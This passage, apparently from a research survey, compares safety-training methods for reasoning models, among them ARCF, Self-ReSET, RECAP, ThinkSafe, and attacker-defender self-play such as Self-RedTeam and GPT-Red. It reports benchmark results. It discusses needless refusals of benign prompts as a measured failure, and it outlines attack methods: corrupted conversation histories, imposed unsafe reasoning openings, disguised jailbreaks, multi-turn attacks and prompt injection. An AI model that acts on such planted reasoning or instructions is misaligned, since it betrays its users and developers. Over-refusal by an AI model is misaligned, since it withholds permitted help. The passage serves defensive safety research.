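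Unsafe reasoning can also reach a model through the conversation history if an interface lets users supply earlier turns with reasoning traces. Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026), in *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, extend the idea behind RECAP to this case. Their method, ARCF, adds four exchanges containing bad reasoning and bad answers before half of the training prompts. The desired response stays the same, and developers can use the method with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO.

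They tested the models with 16 such exchanges. The exchanges before harmful prompts contained unsafe reasoning, and those before benign prompts contained needless refusals:

| Model | Safe answers before training | Safe, GRPO | Safe, GRPO with ARCF | Benign answered, GRPO | Benign answered, GRPO with ARCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 8B (from Llama) | 36.75% | 86.00% | 99.25% | 55.60% | 85.40% |
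| R1 8B (from Qwen3) | 11.00% | 88.75% | 97.50% | 28.80% | 83.80% |
| R1 14B | 6.50% | 19.50% | 99.75% | 62.20% | 86.80% |

Ordinary GRPO protected the two 8B models reasonably well but left the 14B model almost defenceless, so safety training does not reliably work on a model whose history has been corrupted. ARCF's near-perfect scores come from a test that closely resembles its training data. ARCF also raised the share of safe answers by three to seven percentage points against an imposed opening, which its training had not included. Against H-CoT, an attack that makes harmful reasoning look innocent, two models improved by 12 and 20 points and the third got six points worse.

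### Self-ReSET and the model's own mistakes

RECAP and ARCF both prepare their bad reasoning before training starts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that such reasoning may differ from the mistakes that the trained model actually makes, and that it stays the same while the model changes. Their method collects new mistakes throughout training:

1. The model writes rollouts for an ordinary training prompt, and a guard model labels every token of each trace according to whether the reasoning so far is safe.
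2. If two tokens in a row count as unsafe, the method cuts the trace at the first of them and stores what came before, together with the prompt.
3. New rollouts start from these stored openings. When none are left, training returns to ordinary prompts.
4. The answer earns 1 or 0. On a harmful prompt it has to be safe, and on a benign prompt it has to be safe and must not be a refusal.

The store holds 256 openings and discards the oldest first, so its contents stay up to date with the current model. Rollouts that began from a stored opening never add new openings to the store, which prevents errors from compounding.

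In one of the paper's examples, the trained model starts to excuse a harmful request by supposing that the user may be a student, then reasons that the information could be misused and refuses. Mao and colleagues found that such excuses often come before a harmful answer, so it is useful for a model to learn to recover at this point.

The guard model determines which mistakes the model being trained can learn from. On 2,935 partial traces, with GPT-4o's labels as the standard, 94.2% of the traces the guard flagged were unsafe, but it missed 904 of the unsafe traces, or about 35%. The model being trained does not practise recovering from the failures that the guard misses, which are probably the subtler ones.

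Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 benign prompts. The harmful prompts were direct requests, so the jailbreaks in the test were unfamiliar. The table shows the share of safe answers without any imposed opening:

| Model | Test | Before | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 7B | WildJailbreak | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| R1 7B | FORTRESS | 49.6% | 66.4% | 69.5% | 82.4% |
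| R1 8B | WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| R1 8B | FORTRESS | 48.0% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | WildJailbreak | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | FORTRESS | 48.9% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 77.2% |

Self-ReSET was the safest in every row. All three models still answered at least 96% of XSTest's benign prompts, and their mathematics scores barely changed. Llama-Guard-3 scored safety in these tests, while a different guard model supplied the training reward, so the gains are unlikely to come from exploiting Llama-Guard-3.

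The comparison may understate RECAP's performance. Its code was not yet public, so Zhang and colleagues built their own version and gave it the same binary reward as Self-ReSET. Peng and colleagues had found that a binary safety reward lowered RECAP's score on WildJailbreak from 88.8% to 82.2%.

RECAP also did no better than DAPO on Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed openings help less as models reason better. But when Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with RECAP, it scored 10 points higher on WildJailbreak than with DAPO, so a difference in implementation could explain the Qwen3-8B result instead.

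### Recovering from a model's own unsafe traces

Zhang and colleagues also imposed openings from unsafe traces that the models themselves had written in response to WildJailbreak prompts. They varied how much of the trace to impose, from 50 tokens to all of it. These are the shares of safe answers at the two extremes:

| Model | Imposed text | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 7B | 50 tokens | 31.3% | 38.9% | 74.8% |
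| R1 7B | Whole trace | 11.5% | 14.5% | 39.7% |
| R1 8B | 50 tokens | 52.8% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| R1 8B | Whole trace | 22.0% | 40.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 tokens | 56.6% | 60.4% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Whole trace | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

The test favours Self-ReSET, which used openings of this kind in training, but it also suggests that RECAP's earlier results depended partly on an easier test. When its whole trace was replaced, Peng and colleagues' 8B model gave safe answers 98% of the time, compared with 41% for the version tested here. The earlier test used direct requests and reasoning from a weak model. Here the request was a jailbreak and the reasoning was of a kind the model was inclined to produce, so both the prompt and the trace pushed it towards a harmful answer.

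Both methods failed on most H-CoT prompts, though Self-ReSET did much better than RECAP. The 7B model gave safe answers 2.0% of the time with RECAP and 23.5% with Self-ReSET, and the 8B model did so 10.5% and 37% of the time.

### Corrective intervention and preference pairs

Preference optimization offers another way to teach recovery. In *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* (September 2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Self-ReSET, turn an unsafe trace back towards safety and train the model with preference pairs. *Self-ReSET* classes their method with those that insert a special marker or word into flawed reasoning to redirect it. (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, insert such a reminder while the model is running, without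 further training.)

Training on preference pairs can directly teach a model to recover if one trace in each pair turns back from unsafe reasoning and the other continues it. This provides a training signal even on prompts where reinforcement learning would provide none because all of the model's own rollouts would be unsafe. According to Zhang and colleagues' *Self-ReSET* paper, the drawback is that the model learns to fit the fixed corrections in its data and explores few of its own.

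The nearest measured comparison involves an older method. Backtracking, which Zhang, Chi and colleagues introduced in 2024, teaches a model to write a reset marker and start again after an unsafe beginning. It uses supervised fine-tuning followed by preference pairs. Peng and colleagues tested it on the 8B R1 model:

| Test | DAPO | Backtracking | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT with unsafe opening, safe | 79.23% | 67.51% | 98.70% |
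| WildJailbreak, safe | 72.90% | 74.00% | 88.75% |
| FORTRESS, safe | 68.86% | 78.52% | 86.84% |
| XSTest, answered | 78.00% | 75.00% | 91.87% |

Backtracking did better than DAPO on FORTRESS but worse under an imposed opening, where a reset should be most useful. It allows only one restart and predates the R1 models, so its weakness here does not mean corrective intervention would fail the same way.

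### Unfamiliar attacks

The source of the bad reasoning affects which failures a model gets to practise on:

| Method | Who writes the bad reasoning | Changes during training | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Other models | No | Rewards for its answers |
| Self-ReSET | The model itself | Yes | Rewards for its answers |
| Corrective intervention | Prepared flawed traces | No | Preference pairs |

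Fixed openings cover only the mistakes that their developers collected. But RECAP still improved safety against attacks on the prompt alone, and openings from a Llama model worked as well as those from an R1 model. The training evidently generalises beyond the particular texts it uses.

Self-ReSET probably leads on WildJailbreak and FORTRESS because it trains on the model's own mistakes, which more closely resemble the failures that occur when an attacker writes only the prompt. However, training covers only the mistakes that the training prompts provoke. As the model learns to refuse direct requests from the start, those prompts should produce fewer unsafe traces to store, even if an unfamiliar jailbreak would still produce many.

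Someone who can write the reasoning trace can include mistakes the model would not make itself. Zhang and colleagues tested RECAP on the kind of opening Self-ReSET uses but did not report Self-ReSET's score on the kind RECAP uses, so it is unclear which method protects better against reasoning from another model. A developer could train on both kinds of opening, since the two methods use the same algorithm and similar rewards.

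## Training against an attacker that also learns

Self-ReSET keeps updating its supply of bad reasoning, but its training prompts stay the same. TARS took some of its prompts from an attacking program, but only before reinforcement learning began. Once a model refuses every harmful prompt in a fixed set, it can learn nothing more from those prompts, even if a new one could still trick it.

The alternative is to train an attacker alongside the defender. The attacker earns a reward when its adversarial prompts work, and the defender earns a reward for handling them well. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new attacks. In self-play, one model takes both roles, while other methods train two separate models.

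### One round of self-play

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles under different instructions. A round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or benign seed prompt from WildJailbreak, reasons privately and rewrites the prompt. A harmful seed should keep its aim but become harder to recognise. A benign seed should look suspicious but stay harmless.
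2. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. It also reasons privately, then answers.
3. A judge, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. Both roles receive their rewards, and the update changes the parameters they share.

The main part of the reward is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses:

$$R_D = a\,h + b\,c, \qquad R_A = -R_D$$

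Here *h* is 1 for a harmless answer and −1 for a harmful one. The term *c* is 1 if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a benign one, and −1 otherwise. If both weights *a* and *b* are 1, the rewards are as follows:

| Prompt | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Benign | Harmless, helpful answer | 2 | −2 |
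| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Half of the seed prompts are benign. A defender that refuses everything loses reward on these, and the attacker gains by provoking needless refusals. The defender also gets half of the seeds of each kind without rewriting, so it keeps practising on ordinary requests.

Both roles receive a bonus for using the correct format. The attacker receives another if the judge, WildGuard, gives the rewritten prompt the same label as its seed, which discourages the attacker from turning benign seeds into harmful prompts. But the attacker also loses this bonus when it disguises a harmful prompt well enough to fool WildGuard, so training favours attacks that WildGuard can still recognise.

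The update uses REINFORCE++ and normalises advantages separately for each role. Otherwise, a defender that won most rounds would get positive advantages for nearly all its answers, and the attacker would get negative ones for nearly all its prompts. Liu and colleagues found separate normalisation critical for training one model on opposite rewards.

### What the guarantee says

Self-RedTeam comes with a theorem about an idealised version of the game:

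$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The attacker *π*_A chooses a prompt *x*, the defender *π*_D chooses an answer *y*, and *r* is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, the defender at equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely.

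At equilibrium, the defender never gives an unsafe answer. Suppose it did for some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's average reward at equilibrium can't be above −1. But a defender that always refused would get at least 0, so the defender could gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

This argument holds only if the attacker can send any prompt and a refusal never scores below 0. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so the theorem does not cover cases where the reward model is wrong. Most importantly, the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

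The bonuses for format and matching labels are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on which strategies each side may use, and say the proof still applies unchanged. However, one limit prohibits the defender from refusing benign prompts, which excludes the always-refusing defender used in the proof. A repaired proof could use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones safely, but this would require the assumption that such a defender is available.

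In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object that the guarantee holds only on average. A defender that varies its answers could occasionally give an unsafe one, as long as its safe answers earned enough reward to compensate. Their own theorem uses a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. An unsafe answer can't be the best one if a safe refusal is available, so this equilibrium rules out occasional failures. However, it assumes ideal behaviour on prompts that never appear in training.

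*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which introduces the AdvGame method, questions the zero-sum assumption because the attacker's and defender's goals differ but are not exact opposites.

In practice, training can end far from a safe equilibrium. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together, using Qwen3-8B as an agent that plans and uses tools. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original model and 49.8% of the time against the final defender.

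### Compared with fixed prompts

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them with its safety training removed. None was a reasoning model, but the prompt template and format bonus taught them to write traces. The comparison models trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. These are the results for the 14B model:

| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | HarmBench attack success | Disguised benign prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
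|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without traces | 30.8% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| Fixed prompts and fine-tuning | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and fine-tuning | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's response over a stronger model's, so it reflects general helpfulness. The fine-tuning in the last two rows uses the model's own earlier responses to ordinary prompts and runs alongside reinforcement learning to preserve conversational quality.

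Self-play made the model safer than fixed prompts did, but fine-tuning reduced that gain. With fine-tuning, self-play had no advantage on HarmBench's adversarial prompts for the 7B Qwen model (16.1% against 15.9%) or the standard Llama model (14.4% against 13.7%). It kept an advantage on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seed prompts.

The fixed set appears to have contained only the plain seeds, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of an attacker that learns from the benefit of having any adversarial prompts at all. Wen and colleagues ran a cleaner test on Qwen2.5-7B. Their attacker and defender are separate models, and in one version they froze the attacker after teaching it to rewrite prompts:

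| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | XSTest benign prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker | 19.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

In this experiment, the learning attacker made the defender more helpful but slightly easier to trick. The advantage of joint training was therefore a better balance between helpfulness and resistance to attacks.

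### Keeping the attacks varied

An attacker that trains against a fixed defender tends to repeat whatever works. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 prompts from each of two attackers into 35 known tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3% of the prompts from the attacker trained against a fixed defender, while no tactic exceeded 29.8% for the attacker trained through self-play. But the self-play attacker's prompts were only about 4% more varied in meaning than those of an untrained attacker. Self-play seems mainly to prevent the loss of variety that training against a fixed defender causes.

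Attacks can lose variety even when the defender keeps changing. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that joint training with GRPO tends to make attacks less varied, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three iterations, but the average score for how convincing its successes were fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. Training can appear to stabilise because the attacker has stopped finding good new attacks, even if the defender still has weaknesses.

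In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in MAGIC. After 150 training steps, its attacker succeeded 43.9% of the time against four models from outside the game. After 300 steps, it succeeded only 14.3% of the time, less often than an untrained attacker (33.5%).

DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories and 10 styles, and rewards the attacker for filling the emptier cells:

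$$R_{\mathrm{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{H(A \cup \{x\}) - H(A)}{\max_b\,[H(A \cup \{x_b\}) - H(A)] + \delta}\right)$$

*A* is the store of past attacks, *H* measures how evenly they cover the grid, *x*_b is a hypothetical attack in cell *b*, and *δ* is a small constant. An attack in the emptiest cell receives a bonus of about 1, and one that makes coverage less even receives none. With this bonus, the attacker's success rate against the same four models reached 67.7% after 300 steps.

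The defender can also forget how to handle earlier attacks. DACE therefore mixes old successful attacks into the defender's training and estimates the chance that each one still works as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

where *s* and *f* count its past successes and failures. Both counts shrink by 10% each round, so recent results matter more. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also replays past experience, but with one model in both roles.

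Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory, but the two roles can interfere with each other. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker based on the standard Llama model refused about a quarter of its rewriting tasks, though the defender still became safer. The Qwen attackers almost never refused.

### What hidden reasoning contributes

Neither side in Self-RedTeam sees the other's reasoning, and the judge does not score it. Removing these reasoning traces made the attacks less varied. It also made the standard Llama model refuse far more disguised benign prompts, answering 52.8% of them, compared with 85.2% with traces. Liu and colleagues highlight a recovery to 93.6%, but that figure includes the effect of fine-tuning. However, the model was less safe with traces, complying with 14.0% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, compared with 2.4% without.

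On the 14B Qwen model, reasoning traces made little difference to safety or over-refusal, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell sharply unless the traces were combined with fine-tuning. The win rate also fell when the prompts were fixed, so the new reasoning format, rather than the attacker, probably caused the drop.

When Wen and colleagues required the defender to write a reasoning trace, the share of XSTest's benign prompts it answered fell from 94.5% to 70.0%, so they required a trace only from the attacker. Both groups started with chat models, so their results may reflect the effects of teaching a model an unfamiliar format more than the value of reasoning to a model that already reasons well.

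### Attackers from outside the game

A defender could learn to beat its training partner without becoming hard to trick in general. Liu and colleagues therefore tested Self-RedTeam against outside attack programs, using judges that had not supplied the training reward. On the 7B Qwen model, PAIR's success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% and AutoDAN's from 55.5% to 33.6%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 88% to 80%.

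Wen and colleagues retested the published 7B model, and Yu and colleagues added DACE under the same procedure. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench behaviours:

| Defender | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.9% | 44.4% | 63.8% | 75.0% | 94.9% |
| Self-RedTeam | 22.5% | 31.9% | 40.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% |
| MAGIC | 11.3% | 25.3% | 35.6% | 54.7% | 85.4% |
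| DACE | 10.3% | 17.8% | 33.4% | 42.8% | 79.1% |

The gains carry over to attackers not used in training, but they are much smaller against the strongest ones, such as X-Teaming. X-Teaming's success rates are high partly because it counts as successful if any of ten strategies works. Self-RedTeam and DACE also trained only on single prompts, so their training included no conversations that reveal their purpose gradually. Wen and colleagues extended MAGIC's game to several turns for this test, but X-Teaming still succeeded on most requests.

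*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) also uses longer conversations, with three-turn self-play attacks. Attacks succeeded less often against its defender models than against the original models on nearly every topic in AdvBench and WildJailbreak.

### Joint training of reasoning models

In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which already write reasoning traces. Their method adds a third learner, an evaluator that judges the answers. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe answer with useful guidance. The attacker's reward also depends on its success against several other models, with a penalty for repeating itself.

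After ten iterations, the attack success rate against the 14B defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench. Its score on a mathematics competition barely changed, from 71.7% to 71.6%. But these safety tests use fixed prompts, not an outside attacker that adapts to the defender. Tan and colleagues also do not report how often the defender refuses harmless prompts, which matters because their seed prompts were all harmful.

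The evaluator may be a weak point in the smaller models. The 4B version's accuracy at sorting answers into the three categories rose only from 48.2% to 56.2%, while the 14B version's reached 98.2%.

OpenAI has used joint training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Its main task was prompt injection, planting instructions that conflict with what the user or developer wants. The attacker could test drafts on the defender before submitting one. The defender earned its reward for completing the original task despite the attack, so it gained nothing by refusing to work.

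When OpenAI trained an attacker against only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than those trained against frozen attackers. Unlike Wen and colleagues' frozen attacker, OpenAI's frozen attackers had no special training in attacking.

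OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It kept the stronger half of a set of attacks for testing and left some kinds of task out of training entirely, including agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests. It also resisted every attack in a collection people wrote for a 2025 competition, after OpenAI corrected one grading error. Those attacks predate GPT-5.6, so this result does not show how it would fare against people who could adapt to it.

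One group of tests resembles an imposed opening because the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, although it appears in the model's input rather than in its reasoning trace. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, but the two models differ in more than this training.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has been trained less on jailbreaks that seek harmful content, and their main results for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed to refuse many of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks.

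## Reinforcement learning compared with other safety training

Making a model safer with reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. Even plain GRPO has to generate a group of full responses for every prompt. Supervised fine-tuning on a thousand good examples takes much less compute, and inserting a reminder while the model is thinking requires no training.

In direct comparisons, reinforcement learning made models safer than fine-tuning on another model's responses did. Much of this advantage may come from training the model on its own responses, which can be done without a reward.

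### The same prompts, trained both ways

Jia and colleagues trained models in two ways on the prompts from STAR-1, the set of about 1,000 harmful requests with responses from DeepSeek-R1. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated those responses. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own, an existing reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 scored them, and REINFORCE++ updated the policy. These are the results on two safety tests, graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and competition mathematics (AIME 2024):

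| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.24% | 46.30% |
| R1 7B | Supervised | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.54% | 46.88% |
| R1 7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.68% | 49.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.53% | 74.22% |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.79% | 74.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.33% | 75.16% |

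Reinforcement learning produced the safest version of each model, but supervised fine-tuning achieved most of the safety improvement. The differences in reasoning performance are small. The 7B model's gain of 3.2 percentage points on AIME is about one more problem out of 30, and the supervised version of Qwen3-8B did better at science.

Jia and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which makes the safety gains hard to interpret. AIR-Bench counts refusals, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Reinforcement learning led by 0.07 on AIR-Bench for both models, but only by 0.02 and 0.03 on AttaQ, where a reward model scores the answers. Training that simply made the models quicker to refuse could produce this pattern. Kim and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone taught blanket refusal, and STAR-1's prompts are all harmful. Fine-tuning on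 STAR-1 also causes over-refusal, so it is unclear which version would refuse more benign requests.

The experiment also did not cover models above 8 billion parameters or attacks that target the model under test. Kim and colleagues included such attacks and a test of over-refusal in their comparison, and they also found that reinforcement learning performed better than supervised fine-tuning.

Neither experiment shows why reinforcement learning did better. The supervised models learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, while the reinforcement learning models learned from their own responses and a reward. Either the source of the responses or the use of a reward could explain the result.

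### Uncertainty within the trace

Jia and colleagues looked for an explanation in words such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively", where a trace may change direction. They measured the model's uncertainty about the next token at these points by its entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

Here *p* is the probability of each possible token *j* at position *t*. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token, and it rises as the probability spreads over more options. To compare the versions on identical text, the researchers made all of them follow passages that the original 7B model had written:

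| Training | Entropy on harmful questions | Entropy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| Supervised | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 3.00 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning suppresses unsafe exploration while preserving the exploration that mathematics needs, and that supervised training restricts both. However, low entropy indicates certainty, and a model can be certain about a harmful continuation. The explanation for mathematics also fits poorly with the scores, since the supervised version had the lowest entropy on the AIME problems yet solved slightly more of them than the original model.

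### Why a model's own responses may help

Jia and colleagues also cite Shenfeld et al. (2025) for the claim that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they do not test it separately. The idea is that on-policy training raises the probability of responses the model already sometimes gives. The model may be much less likely to produce another model's responses, and training it to reproduce them can disturb abilities unrelated to safety.

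One result fits this explanation. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 raised the R1 model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. The R1 model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and STAR-1's text was more predictable to it than to Granite. Reinforcement learning raised Granite's score by more than 0.05. However, Granite started with a higher score, so it had less room to improve.

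Lee and colleagues, who developed ThinkSafe, give the idea a mathematical form. Let *p* be the original model and *α* the probability that one of its responses passes a safety filter. For any distribution *r* of training responses that all pass the filter,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log\alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

where *p*⁺ is the original model restricted to the responses that pass. The left side measures how far the training responses are from the original model. The first term on the right is unavoidable, and is about 1.39 if a quarter of the model's responses are safe. The second term is zero only if the training responses match the model's own safe ones. Responses from another model usually add to the distance, even if they are equally safe.

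Reinforcement learning has nearly the same target. Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study published by Amazon, give the policy that maximises a reward *R* with a KL penalty of weight *β*. In simplified form, it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a safe response earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one 0, and *β* is 0.04, as in DeepSeek's mathematics training. The best policy then multiplies the probability of each safe response by *e*²⁵, or about 72 billion, relative to each unsafe one, which makes it almost identical to *p*⁺. In principle, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on filtered responses from the same model can therefore lead to the same policy, although actual training runs stop well before reaching it.

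Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not guarantee better reasoning, but their experiments suggest that the source of the responses matters. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 percentage points of reasoning accuracy after training on safe responses from an R1 model of similar size, but only 0.5 points after training on its own. Imitating a weaker reasoner can't fully explain the difference, because the R1 model also lost accuracy when it trained on responses from Qwen3. Training on another model's responses does not always reduce reasoning accuracy, since Qwen3-8B's rose from 76.08% to 78.59% after fine-tuning on STAR-1.

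### ThinkSafe compared with GRPO

A model that usually complies with a harmful request produces few safe responses to learn from. ThinkSafe therefore adds an instruction to refuse while the model writes its training responses, but only to harmful prompts. The model then trains on the filtered responses without the instruction, so it learns to refuse without being told to.

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. The safety error is the same four-test average as in the Beacon results:

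| Training | Safety error | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.22% | 44.95% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.65% | 43.97% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |

ThinkSafe made the model safer than GRPO did in about a seventh of the time, including the time to generate its data. The model trained with GRPO was still slightly better at reasoning. Lee and colleagues nearly closed that gap by replacing ThinkSafe's ordinary loss on benign prompts with a KL term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

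The GRPO baseline was basic. Its reward covered safety and format but not helpfulness, and most of its training settings came from the ThinkSafe runs. The model is also very small, but the result does not seem specific to small models, since plain GRPO also did much worse than ThinkSafe on Qwen3-8B in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Llama-Guard-3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged harmfulness in the tests, which could have inflated the results. When Lee and colleagues filtered the data with WildGuard instead, Qwen3-8B's error was 5.05%, compared with 4.50% with Llama-Guard-3, so the choice of filter made little difference.

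ThinkSafe also did better than fine-tuning on STAR-1 for six of the seven models in the main experiments. The exception was the 8B R1 model built from Llama, which had an error of 13.59% after fine-tuning on STAR-1 and 19.09% after ThinkSafe. However, that model refused 12.0% of XSTest's safe prompts after fine-tuning on STAR-1, compared with 1.6% after ThinkSafe.

### Whether the reward is necessary

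On-policy self-distillation helps to separate the effect of a reward from the effect of on-policy training. As in GRPO, the model writes new rollouts throughout training, but the training signal comes from a frozen copy of the model instead of a reward model. The frozen copy processes the same text plus an instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful, and training moves the model towards the copy's probabilities for each token.

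GRPO and self-distillation reached the same reasoning accuracy, but the safety error was about eight percentage points lower with self-distillation. In this experiment, on-policy training seems to have mattered more for reasoning than the reward did. Self-distillation may have led to the lower safety error because it gives the model guidance on every token, while GRPO gives it one number for the whole response. A single comparison on a 0.6B model can't settle the question.

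Training a model on its own responses is not enough to make it safer, because something has to favour the safe responses. Lee and colleagues tested a version of ThinkSafe without the instruction to refuse. They sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B's safety error rose slightly after this training, from 19.6% to 21.3%.

The filter explains much of this failure. If half of a model's responses to a prompt are safe, all five will be safe, as the filter requires, only about 3% of the time, so training mostly covers prompts that the model already handles well. Keeping every prompt with at least one safe response would retain about 97% of the prompts with this even split. That would be a fairer test of self-generated data, and it would resemble one round of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for safe responses and 0 for unsafe ones.

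An instruction to refuse works only if the model can recognise and refuse harmful requests when told to. Lee and colleagues expect ThinkSafe to work less well on models without earlier safety training, and suggest that such models may first need training with rewards or on another model's examples.

Rewards are also easy to adapt to new situations. RECAP and Self-ReSET can score whatever a model writes after an unsafe opening, and an attacker that learns can supply new prompts. Lee and colleagues did not test ThinkSafe on longer conversations or under forced thinking. In Peng and colleagues' tests, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning resisted imposed openings better than models trained with Backtracking, which uses supervised examples and preference pairs. The case for reinforcement learning is therefore stronger under forced thinking than on ordinary harmful prompts.

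### Better examples from other models

The quality of the training examples can matter as much as the training method. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on DeepSeek-R1's responses to jailbreaks. The PAIR attack still succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 76% before training, even though a guard model had removed unsafe responses from the training data.

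Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to a pattern they call weak vacillation. In its reasoning trace, the model rejects the harmful request but hesitates over an innocent-looking part of the jailbreak, such as a role it is supposed to play. The guard model removed most other faults, so the share of examples with this pattern rose from 33% to 66%. The researchers then instructed DeepSeek-R1 to refuse harmful requests at once, without considering other ways to comply. Fine-tuning on the new responses lowered PAIR's success rate to 13%, while the average over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from about 2% to 7.5%.

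Changing only the examples reduced the attack success rate by 50 percentage points. The result of a comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can therefore depend heavily on the examples used.

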